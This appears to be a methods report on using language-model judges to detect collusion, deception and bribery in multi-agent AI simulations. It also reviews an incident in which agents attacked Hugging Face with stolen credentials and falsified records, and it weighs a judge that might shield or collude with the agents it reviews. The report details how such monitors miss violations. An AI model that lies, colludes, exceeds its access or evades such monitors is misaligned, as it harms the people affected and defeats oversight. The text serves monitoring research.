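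The definition should also specify whether talk alone counts. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), which studies monitors that read models' internal activations, treats this as a choice between counting every attempt and counting only successful collusion. Nakamura and colleagues measured both talk and action. An LLM judge scored agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5, while code calculated whether the suspected colluders came closer to their best possible rewards than the other agents did. They compared runs in which two agents had a private channel with runs that had only a public one.

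Without any instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, but the judge's score rose by a point or more for only two. Eleven of 19 is close to what chance would produce, so much of that advantage may be noise. When the pair were prompted to maximise their joint reward, each measure rose for 15 models, yet the two were still slightly negatively correlated. Some agents planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions.

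It therefore seems best to record agreement and withholding separately. The refined question could be: in what share of runs do two or more stewards agree to refuse requests, and then refuse more often than before, while the store holds enough to meet them? A language model can identify the agreement, and code can check the refusal rates and the stock.

### Putting many agents on one clock

An agreement can only explain refusals that come after it, so the database needs to put all agents' actions on a common timeline. Emergence World writes every agent's actions to one database, but other systems keep a separate transcript for each agent.

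*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had to merge about 1,300 transcripts. These had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions.

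The database should record each message's writer and recipients, when it was sent, and when it entered each recipient's input. In Emergence World, agents read their messages with a separate tool, so a message can go unread for hours. If steward B refuses a request at 10:10 but doesn't read steward A's proposal until 10:30, the proposal can't have caused the refusal, even if A sent it before 10:10.

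Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To check for missing transcripts, they sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. The database should therefore take actions from the environment's own records where possible, rather than from the transcripts.

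The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that showing which events depended on which requires a graph, not just a chronological log. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) builds such a graph from the logs of multi-agent systems, then works backwards from an error and ranks the possible causes without using a language model. Another survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), reports that AgentTrace links events by sequence, communication and shared data. For the stewards, one could trace a refused request back to the messages that the refusing steward had read. Such a link shows that the steward knew of the proposal, but not that the proposal caused the refusal.

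The database should also prevent the same event from being counted more than once. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1.2 million message-board entries, but most were fragments of files. After reassembly, the entries came to roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages.

In Emergence World, one false claim sent to five neighbours became five flags, and the Claude world's 29 deception flags came from about six episodes. Akkil and colleagues recommend comparing rates per action instead of raw counts, but the rate still depends on how an agent sends its messages. Suppose an agent takes 95 honest actions and tells one lie to five neighbours. If it tells them all at once, 1 of its 96 actions is a lie, or about 1%, but if it messages each neighbour separately, the rate is 5 in 100, or 5%. Code can avoid counting the same lie repeatedly by merging near-identical messages that one sender writes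 within a short period, and storing the number of recipients as a separate measure of reach.

### What the judge should return

Code can count the stewards' refusals if each one is a call to the same tool. A keyword search would miss many agreements, because a message like "let's keep the doors shut until Friday" may contain none of the expected words. Keyword search also missed refusals in the cybersecurity exercises. Dubois and colleagues recommend running several methods in parallel and reading the cases where they disagree.

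If a language model does the reading, it can give several types of answer:

| Answer | Question for the stewards | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Did two stewards agree to withhold energy? | Hides the difference between an unanswered proposal and no proposal |
| Category | Which kind of exchange was this? | Needs a clear definition for every category |
| Count | How many agreements were there? | Models may count less reliably than they answer yes or no |
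| Scale | How strong was the agreement, from 0 to 5? | Scores can cluster at a few values |
| Comparison | Which of two exchanges shows clearer withholding? | The order of presentation can bias the answer, and the result isn't a rate |

Categories suit this question because the innocent cases matter. They could be "no agreement", "unanswered proposal", "agreement to withhold", "agreement to conserve" and "other". The judge can use "other" for cases the researcher didn't foresee, such as stewards who agree to delay every request without refusing any. If it labels many cases "other", the definitions need to be revised.

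Dubois and colleagues also advise asking the judge for an explanation before its verdict. This makes the stated reasoning more faithful and can reveal that the judge has misread the question, though it helps less with models that already reason before answering. The judge should also cite the passages it relies on, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the log. If it quotes them word for word, code can check that the quotes appear in the log, but a person still has to decide whether they support the verdict.

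The definition should include examples of what does and doesn't count. The negative examples could include stewards saving energy for a shortage and a steward rejecting a proposal to withhold. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* uses similar test cases, including agents that coordinate honestly in private and agents that refuse an instruction to collude.

Adding examples to a judge's prompt can make a large difference, but only if the model is good enough to use them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested judges on 20 runs in which agents colluded by counting cards and passing coded messages. Qwen3-32B detected one of them with a general prompt, three when the prompt described the scheme, and two when it also included examples. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 19 when given the description, but wrongly flagged nine honest runs. With examples added, it detected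 all 20 and flagged no honest runs.

### Action, thread or time window

The researcher also has to decide how much of the log the judge reads at once. Suppose steward A sends the same message to B and C, proposing to refuse all requests until the other agents vote to raise the stewards' pay. B replies "Agreed", and C doesn't answer. Together, A and B refuse 3 of 12 requests the day before the message and 11 of 12 the day after. C refuses 1 of 6 on both days.

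| Unit | What the judge can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A's proposal, flagged twice because A sent it twice | The agreement, because "Agreed" means nothing alone, and the refusals, because each is allowed |
| One conversation thread | A single agreement between A and B | The refusals, which happen in other conversations |
| One day of the whole population | The agreement and the rise in refusals | Possibly the two-message exchange, which is easy to overlook among a day's actions |

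Judging single actions works for harms that are complete in one message, such as a threat, and it identifies the exact line in the log. A thread is the natural unit for judging an agreement because it contains both the offer and the reply. But code has to reconstruct the threads first, and agents may start a conversation in private messages and finish it in the town hall.

A time window can reveal harms that no single transcript shows. Suppose each of the seven other agents asks one steward for energy and gets a polite refusal. Each agent's transcript contains one refusal, and each steward's contains two or three. Only the combined record shows that all seven got no energy while the store was 80% full. Window boundaries are arbitrary, so a proposal on Monday night and the refusals on Tuesday might fall into different windows. Overlapping the windows helps, but it creates duplicate flags that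 the researcher must remove.

Larger units need fewer calls to the judge, but judges tend to lose accuracy as their input grows. The Emergence World logs cover 64 days across the five worlds, so a judge could read them one day at a time in 64 calls, with an average of about 1,100 actions per call.

Dubois and colleagues gave their refusal judge whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. A steward can likewise back out of an agreement, so a judge that stops reading at the word "Agreed" may record a plan that never took effect.

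Combining units works best for the stewards. The judge reads threads to find the agreement, and code then compares refusals before and after it. The refusal rate for A and B rises from 25% to 92%, while C's stays at 17%. Together with the stock level, this is much stronger evidence of withholding by agreement than either the messages or the refusals alone.

### Checking the judge and using its results

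People validate the judge by labelling a sample of flagged and unflagged cases, ideally without seeing its verdicts. The labels can show how often the judge is wrong and whether the definition needs changing. When Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal judge, they noticed that some agents gave up by claiming a challenge was unsolvable, so they added this to the definition of indirect refusal. They also recommend validating the whole set-up again after switching models, because models can respond differently to the same prompt.

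The final step is to analyze the judge's output with ordinary statistics, counting each run as one observation no matter how many threads the judge flagged in it. For example, one could compare the share of runs with withholding when the stewards can message each other to the share when they can't.

### How Emergence World's classifier worked

Akkil and colleagues sent all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds to Gemini 2.5 Flash in batches of 50, which took about 1,410 calls. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's answers less variable. Their prompt listed five categories: violence, theft, arson or destruction, deception, and resource hoarding. They instructed the model to judge every action, expect most to be harmless, and flag only clear breaches. For each action, the model returned a verdict, any categories that applied, and a confidence score, which the researchers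 didn't use in their totals. The model gave reasons only for the actions it flagged, so there are no explanations to review for the cases it missed.

The pipeline had one clear strength, which is that it left out no tool. It could therefore find a lie or a plan in a diary entry or a to-do list as well as in a message. But the judge saw very little of the context:

- The software cut each action's detail field at 300 characters, or about 50 words, so a proposal at the end of a long speech would have disappeared.
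- The judge saw only the other actions in the same batch. The Gemini world's agents took roughly 860 actions a day between them, so a batch covered about 80 minutes if the actions were in time order. A promise made in the morning and broken in the evening would have been in different batches.
- The input was a list of actions, without a table of the agents' current balances, so the judge often couldn't check an agent's claim to have no credits.

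These limits explain why the classifier found no resource hoarding. The prompt defined hoarding as accumulating far beyond need while others lack, and judging that requires several agents' balances over time. The definition also excluded single large transactions, which is reasonable but removed the most obvious sign of hoarding that a single action could show. Agents hoard mainly by keeping their credits, which produces no action to classify, so the zero count is almost no evidence about whether they hoarded.

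When a call to the classifier failed, the software recorded all 50 actions in the batch as harmless, without any warning. The Claude and Grok worlds each lost four batches this way and the Gemini world lost one, for up to 450 actions in total. This is 0.6% of the whole log, but the Grok world had only about 4,000 actions, so it may have lost 5% of them. The classifier flagged about one in ten actions in that world, so it might have flagged about 20 more in the missing batches. The software should have retried each failed call and, if it failed again, recorded the actions as unclassified.

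### What Inspect Scout offers

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for running judges over large numbers of transcripts. UK AISI worked with the company Meridian Labs to build it (UK AISI, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*). By default, Scout catches and reports failed scans so that the user can retry them (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Scout*).

Custom code can still turn a missing answer into a negative one. An example in Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners* prompts the judge to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No", then records any reply that doesn't begin with "Yes" as negative. If the judge explains first and then answers yes, the code records a no.

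The ready-made judge in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* avoids this by requiring an explanation that cites numbered messages, with the verdict on the last line. By default it removes system messages, which usually contain an agent's standing instructions. If the operator had told the stewards to ration energy, that instruction would be missing from the judge's input unless the researcher changed this setting.

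Scout can turn a multi-agent transcript into a timeline, a tree of "spans" that each represent an agent or another component. The judge reads each span separately. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* describes a depth setting that controls whether the judge reads only the main agent, the main agent and the sub-agents it called directly, or every level. This suits a coding agent that delegates work to helpers.

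It suits a town where all agents are equals less well, because there is no main agent and Scout doesn't combine results from different spans. A researcher could get around this by merging the logs first and importing each thread or time window as one transcript. Scout also automatically skips single-turn helper agents that have their own system prompts. If each steward were a fresh model call that approved or refused one request, Scout might skip the agents under investigation.

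In March 2026, Meridian Labs (2026) added automatic chunking for long transcripts. Scout splits the messages into chunks that fit within 80% of the judge's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), asks the same question about each chunk, and combines the answers. The default rule for combining them depends on the type of answer. Suppose that one of ten chunks, and not the last, contains an agreement to withhold energy, and that the judge classifies every chunk correctly:

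| Type of answer | Default rule | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes if any chunk is a yes | Yes |
| Score from 0 to 5 | Average | 0.5, if that chunk scores 5 and the rest score 0 |
| One category | Most common category | No agreement |
| Structured answer with several fields | Last chunk's answer | No agreement |

Switching from a yes-or-no question to categories could therefore make the judge miss nearly every brief agreement in a long log. Researchers can choose another rule, but flagging a transcript whenever any chunk is positive increases false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless ten-chunk transcripts. No rule for combining chunk results helps if a proposal falls at the end of one chunk and the reply at the start of the next, because neither chunk contains both sides of the agreement.

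The analysis tool from Transluce, an AI research organisation, is closer to what the steward example needs. It runs a structured query over a whole collection of agent traces, then has a language model read the results. If the traces record the stock level, the query could collect every refusal that any steward made while the store was nearly full.

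## How often judges are wrong when their flags are checked

Researchers usually check a judge by asking people to reread what it read. For Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues used a stronger test. They checked all 81 deception flags from their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (a 2025 model), against a ledger.

### Checking deception flags against the ledger

The researchers checked each flag against the timestamped record of credit transfers, thefts and rewards; the balances the software reported when agents recharged or stole; and the tables of proposals and tool calls.

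| World | Flags | Verified | Declared experiments | False | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 39 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

The check confirmed 39 of the judge's 81 flags and found 14 to be false, a precision of 74% on those 53. It left the other 28 unresolved. Precision over all 81 flags is 48% if none of the 28 count as deception and 83% if they all do.

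The 74% also depends heavily on the Claude world, where all 18 settled flags were correct. Many of those flags concern the same few lies, so they are not 18 separate tests of the judge. In the other worlds, 21 of 35 settled flags were correct, or 60%, which is probably a safer estimate for a new sandbox.

Of the 39 verified deceptions, 32 were false claims of poverty. In the Grok world, Mira held about 15 credits while telling everyone it was dying and needed one credit. It repeated the claim without recharging, so an out-of-date balance in its prompt can't explain it. The other seven were other false claims, such as Flora's announcement in the mixed world that an article of the constitution was active, although the town had rejected it.

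A ledger check can show that a statement is false, but not that the speaker knew it was false. Genome's false announcement that it had sent a credit counts as verified deception here, though it could have been a mistake. In a separate audit of misinformation, Akkil and colleagues list an agent's "fabrication" of a resident called Lux. But the town hall had marked a proposal to create Lux as implemented, so the agent may well have believed that Lux existed.

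The 11 declared experiments come from the Claude world, where agents published claims they knew to be false to see how their neighbours would respond. The town's laws rewarded such tests, so a researcher measuring how often agents break their community's norms should not count them. A researcher measuring how often agents mislead each other probably should, since a neighbour who believed the post still ended up with a false belief.

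The uncheckable flags include boasts such as "I rewrote the ledger". Akkil and colleagues set these aside because the sandbox stores no record that would confirm or refute them. But they also say that no tool can alter the ledger, so that boast must be false. It is less clear whether the agent expected anyone to believe it. If even a few of these boasts count as deception, precision is above 48%.

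### True accusations and genuine offers

One typical error was flagging a true accusation as a lie. An agent in the Gemini world complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The judge called this fabricated, but the records show both crimes. Because the judge saw only 50 actions at a time, it may not have seen evidence of either. This kind of error could make a violent town look more dishonest than it is, because more crime leads to more accusations.

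The judge also confused one kind of soft violation with another. In the mixed world, it flagged four messages in which Claude agents offered credits for votes. Akkil and colleagues count these as false positives because the offers contained no false statements, but vote-buying is also a soft violation. If a flag counted as correct whenever the message contained any soft violation, the judge would have been right about at least 43 of the 53 settled flags, or 81%. The prompt had no category for vote-buying, so the judge had no better category for these messages.

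Although the Claude world combined no hard violations with the most verified deception, its agents may not have lied most often. They told 18 verified lies over 150 agent-days, or 0.12 per agent-day. The Grok agents told four over at most 40 agent-days, which is at least 0.10. In the mixed world, none of the 12 verified deceptions came from a Claude agent, and ten came from Gemini agents. (The paper also says that all three flags for Grok agents there held up, which would make 13.)

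All these counts are lower bounds. The audit covered only flagged actions, so it measures precision but not recall. The researchers did confirm that the classifier had flagged every call to the punching, theft and arson tools, but those calls are much easier to recognise than lies.

### Offers that came to nothing

Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes to harm or pressure another agent. To verify a vote purchase, Akkil and colleagues looked for an explicit offer, a transfer of credits and a vote by the recipient for the buyer's proposal. They counted a bribe as completed only if the payment was followed by the harm it was meant to buy.

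They found no completed bribes in any world. In each attempt, the payment never arrived, the target voted the other way, or the recipient returned the money. They count two completed vote purchases, but neither seems to meet their own test. In the Grok world, Flora and Genome traded votes without exchanging any credits. In the mixed world, an agent refunded the credits and announced that it was not for sale.

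As with thefts, both attempted and completed bribes matter. Reporting only the 25 offers would suggest that agents had bought the town's decisions, but a count of completed bribes alone would hide how often they tried.

### Reading the transcript or inspecting the world

In Emergence World, the ledger check came after the judge, so it could remove false alarms but could not find lies that the judge had missed. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, let a judge search the environment state for itself. They compared two judges that used the same model and the same definition of harm:

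- The transcript judge read the task, the agent's tool calls and its final message.
- The state judge saw none of these, but could use read-only tools to inspect the files, settings and other data that the agent left behind.

Setia and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, as their main judge model and also ran GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, on half of one test set. The tasks included file-system attacks, browser attacks, and the 150 computer-use episodes in OS-Harm, which have human safety labels. Both judges gave a verdict on 127 real harms.

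| | State judge caught it | State judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge caught it | 66 | 10 |
| Transcript judge missed it | 33 | 18 |

The transcript judge caught 60% of the harms and the state judge 78%. Flagging an episode when either judge reported harm would catch 86%.

The state judge did better when a harmful action looked routine in the transcript, such as replacing a user's saved payment card with a decoy. The transcript judge caught ten cases that the state judge missed. In eight of them, the agent obeyed a harmful instruction but didn't change anything in the environment. Both judges missed a deleted file in one episode. The state judge couldn't tell it from a file that had never existed, but a snapshot from before the run would solve this.

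The extra catches came with more false alarms. On 86 OS-Harm episodes that people had labelled harmless, the transcript judge raised 6 false alarms and the state judge raised 14. Flagging an episode whenever either judge flagged it would have raised 15. The annotators worked from the transcripts, so some of the state judge's false alarms may have been real harms that they couldn't see.

On OS-Harm, a single judge given both sources caught 69% of the harms, compared with 77% for two separate judges combined, and raised almost as many false alarms (14). On the other two test sets, it trailed them by only an episode or two. The single judge made an average of 7.4 evidence-gathering calls per OS-Harm episode, compared with 18.5 for the state judge, apparently because it relied on the transcript's account instead of checking it.

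The paper's abstract also reports that the combined judge missed more harms than the state judge alone. The detailed results show this only for the browser tasks, where the combined judge missed two harms and the state judge missed one. On OS-Harm, the combined judge missed fewer harms (19) than the state judge (22).

A judge can also miss harm when the transcript makes it sound legitimate. In a small experiment, agents ran the same harmful commands with the same results under differently worded tasks. The transcript judge caught four of six harms when the task asked for a report confirming compliance, and one of six when the task also described the work as authorised. The state judge caught all six both times. The drop from four to one could be chance (p = 0.24). However, in 27 of its 31 misses on the file-system and browser tasks, the transcript judge cited authorisation, instructions or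 routine.

### What carries over to many agents

These were all single-agent tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a judge would do in a town. There is still reason to use both sources there, because a false claim of poverty becomes obvious when someone compares it with the ledger, but a bribe that nobody accepts appears only in the messages.

With many agents, the state judge would have two new problems. First, a lone agent is usually responsible for any damage, but any resident of a town could have burnt a building, so the judge needs the event log to find out who did it. Second, the state keeps changing. An agent that falsely claimed on Monday to have no credits may really have none by Friday, so the judge needs a history of balances, not only the final ones.

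For Emergence World, a state judge could use the ledger to list every gift to an agent that already held at least five credits, then read what the recipient had told the giver beforehand. This could find false pleas for help that the classifier never flagged, which a check of its flags would miss.

On OS-Harm, the transcript and state judges disagreed on only 16% of episodes, so reviewers would save time by reading those first. But the judges were wrong about 15% of the episodes they agreed on, so reviewers should also check a sample of those.

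### Testing judges on planted violations

Another way to check a judge is to create cases with known answers. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, built a tool that edits agent transcripts so that they either break a rule or comply with it. Human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations before the test. The four judges made these errors:

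| Judge | Released | Violations missed, out of 16 | False alarms, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 | 1 |

The miss rates range from 12.5% to 31% and the false-alarm rates from 6% to 25%, but each test used only 16 transcripts, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Dev and colleagues also found that the best panel of three judges was no more accurate than the best single judge. They had planned to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) but replaced it with Opus because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its scores, a problem that a researcher who reads only the scores would not notice.

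Dev and colleagues also tested whether judges stay accurate after changes that shouldn't matter. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests to chatbots, the judges' average accuracy was 68% on exact duplicates, 72% after paraphrasing, and 50% to 62% after changes to spacing and indentation. They conclude that formatting disrupts judges more than rewording does, but the errors on exact duplicates show that formatting explains only part of the shortfall. On FORTRESS, a test set about threats to public safety, however, accuracy was higher after formatting changes (73% to 83%) than after paraphrasing (58%). These samples were also small.

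A judge's sensitivity to style matters when comparing populations that run on different models, because each model writes differently. If the judge makes more errors on one model's style, the two populations can get different flag counts even if they behave equally well. Researchers should therefore check the judge's precision separately for each model.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Many studies report the percentage of cases on which a judge and human annotators agree. When harm is rare, this can be high even if the judge is useless. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

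κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given each side's rate of yes answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative below that.

In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 messages were deceptive, and the judge flagged 50 and was right about 97% of all the messages. By chance, the judge's flags and the correct labels would both be positive for 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of messages and both be negative for 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2%. Chance agreement, Pₑ, is therefore 0.914, and κ is (0.97 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914) = 0.65. A judge that never flagged anything would have a κ of 0.

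In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of several judges on 200 runs by coding agents with the majority label from three people. Gemini 3 Flash dates from December 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

| Problem | Gemini 3 Flash: agreement | κ | Claude Sonnet 4.5: agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the wrong files | 96.5% | 0.85 | 85% | 0.08 |
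| Not following instructions | 72% | 0.37 | 68.5% | −0.12 |
| Needless changes to the environment | 92.5% | −0.01 | 98% | −0.01 |
| Excessive use of resources | 93.5% | −0.02 | 98% | −0.01 |

A third judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), averaged 69% agreement and a kappa of −0.01.

Claude and the people agreed about environment changes on 98% of the 200 runs, so they disagreed on only four. Kappa was negative, which is possible with violations this rare only if the two sides never flagged the same run. Claude therefore caught none of the violations that people found, and people rejected all the ones it flagged.

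Do and colleagues attribute these low kappas mainly to the rarity of the violations, and a handful of cases is indeed too few to show whether a judge is good or bad. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 3 Flash and the annotators never flagged the same environment violation, despite 92.5% agreement. The paper nevertheless uses this judge to report that agents needlessly changed their environment in up to 53% of runs in one setting. Publishing the four counts behind each percentage (both yes, both no and the two kinds of disagreement) would let readers see such problems immediately.

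### Agreement with people

Judges agree with people most closely on narrow questions about what happened. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a judge decided whether one agent had carried out, approved or refused a favour for another, and whether the other had asked for it. Its agreement with human labels on 50 tasks ranged from a kappa of 0.83 to 0.97. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reports complete agreement between GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) and one annotator on 700 transcripts. The model judged whether an agent had made a specified insider trade, hidden the reason in its report and kept up the deception when questioned.

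Broader questions about deception are harder for judges. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), GPT-5.1 (November 2025) had a kappa of 0.82 with human annotators, who rejected 9.3% of the lies it flagged. The researchers had chosen it from several candidates for its agreement with human labels, and the annotators could see the relevant facts. *Lies We Can See* (2026) labels 23 elements of deception in logs of a multi-agent game and reports a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and people.

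But human annotators also disagree with each other. In *Lies We Can See*, kappa between the annotators was 0.79, not much higher than the judge's 0.71. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled multi-agent runs on four dimensions, and the judge's kappa with their majority vote ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. On one dimension, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.40, measured with a version of kappa for several raters. When experts disagree this much, the definition of what they are labelling may need refining before anyone can measure the judge's accuracy.

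Human annotators can also miss what a judge misses. An annotator who read only the complaint against Anvil could not have known that the theft was real. Human labels for such claims are more reliable when annotators can see the ledger.

### When several judges agree

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had six LLM judges rate a chatbot's answers. The judges were GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), Command A and Gemma 3 27B (both March 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025). They measured agreement mainly with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle many raters.

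When the requests involved violence, crime or similar subjects, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. For advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions about people, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, which is no better than chance. This was partly because Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The judges applied different definitions of safety, and the study has no human labels to show which verdicts were right.

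Judges also seem to have trouble assessing manipulation among agents. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of agents navigating New York, three judges agreed moderately well on whether an agent was heading for its goal, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.76. They agreed much less on how susceptible the agent was to manipulation, and the paper does not base strong claims on those scores.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. In the Canadian study, GPT-4o mini, which had also written the answers, gave every answer in the advice category the same safety verdict in all six languages. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right, since a judge that labeled every answer safe would be just as consistent.

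Even when different judges agree, they may be making the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The effective number of independent judges follows the same formula as the effective sample size for runs:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The most accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that one system looked significantly better than another only if they ignored these shared errors.

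*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even higher correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have made all nine wrong on fewer than one. Of the 341 items where the judges were either all right or all wrong, they were wrong on 15%.

Judges can also share errors with the agents they assess. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to accept a wrong answer when they would have made the same mistake, and that some significantly overrate models from their own provider. In Emergence World, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged agents running on Gemini 3 Flash. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led it to miss more deception in the Gemini world, but they have not measured the effect. Running another company's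 judge on the same log would reveal some of the missed cases, and checking a sample of messages that neither judge flagged against the ledger could find lies that both missed.

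## What very long logs do to a judge

Most of those checks used records short enough for a person to reread. The record of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, was far too long for that. Wijk and colleagues, who came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of a word on average.)

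If each transcript contained only a million tokens, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, or about 32 working years. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They left most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed sub-agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

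### How the analysis agents worked

Wijk and colleagues mainly used classifier sweeps, each of which searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour. They ran twelve, looking for behaviour such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents for no personal benefit, and trying to warn humans. GPT-5.6 Sol went through each transcript one context window at a time, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. For each sweep, an analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, looked up parts of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. Wijk and colleagues read these write-ups and spot-checked passages where they could.

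They couldn't keep up even with the write-ups, which came to well over a thousand pages. Two of the sweeps they had little time to read covered large joint projects and team structures, the topics most directly about how the agents behaved as a group.

To trace messages from writers to readers, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol pick the five most important messages an agent wrote in each context window and the ten most important it read, then matched the two lists across transcripts. The resulting database had about 110,000 messages, probably more than the agents sent, because it included failed attempts to post and counted some messages twice. Tracing messages revealed things that no single transcript could show. For example, 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that led back to the same coordinating agent.

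### Estimating what was missing

A database built from transcripts can't show that some transcripts are missing, so the coverage check started from 100 messages on the agents' message board. An analysis agent traced 93 of them to the specific actions that wrote them. It found a likely author for six more but not the action, mostly because part of the likely author's transcript was missing. It could not identify an author for the remaining message.

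With 99 of 100 messages linked to an agent in the dataset, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 94.6% to almost 100%, so this sample alone doesn't quite support the investigators' conclusion of "well over 95%". The interval for finding the action is 86% to 97%, which fits their estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the board's activity. The test covers only the main message board, although agents also communicated elsewhere, and it can't detect a missing agent that read the board but never posted.

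In an earlier version of this check, an analysis agent searched the investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts for 15 sampled messages about the attack and could trace only 3. OpenAI searched for the same 15 in more detail and found 6. It then ran a larger test, which suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and later supplied the fuller set. The agent had therefore missed at least half of the messages it could have found, so a failed search is only weak evidence that a transcript is missing.

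### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some of the errors were plain mistakes. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The sweep for agents that considered warning humans returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. An early sweep for deception missed that the agents under investigation had falsified some of their records, which a more specific sweep later found.

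Other errors were harder to spot because they lay in how the analysis agents described events. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it gave a less accurate account, saying the first analysis may have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

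To catch this kind of error, a person has to read enough of the surrounding transcript to see what the judge's account understates, and the investigators rarely had time for that. Checking that the judge's quotes appear in the log would not catch it, because every quote in a misleading account can be genuine.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Critics replied that the team was too small and its scope too narrow. OpenAI had limited the investigation to seven questions and to events up to July 13, although the agents compromised more of its systems after that date. Both views can be right, because a larger team could have checked much more of the analysis, but reading every transcript once would still have taken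 more than 30 people a full year.

### When the judge resembles its subjects

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI model that the investigators could not query.

The judge may see nothing wrong with behaviour that it would have chosen itself, much as judges tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given. It may also deliberately protect the agents it is reviewing. This second risk was hard to dismiss here because GPT-5.6 Sol agents had cooperated with others in activity they knew to be unwanted. Wijk and colleagues also worried that reading the transcripts might give the judge the idea of colluding. They did not notice the judge lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have.

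Critics argued that the method would fail in the most dangerous case, where models are working together against people. Some asked whether the investigators could have used another company's models. Using them would probably reduce both risks, although models from different companies also share many errors.

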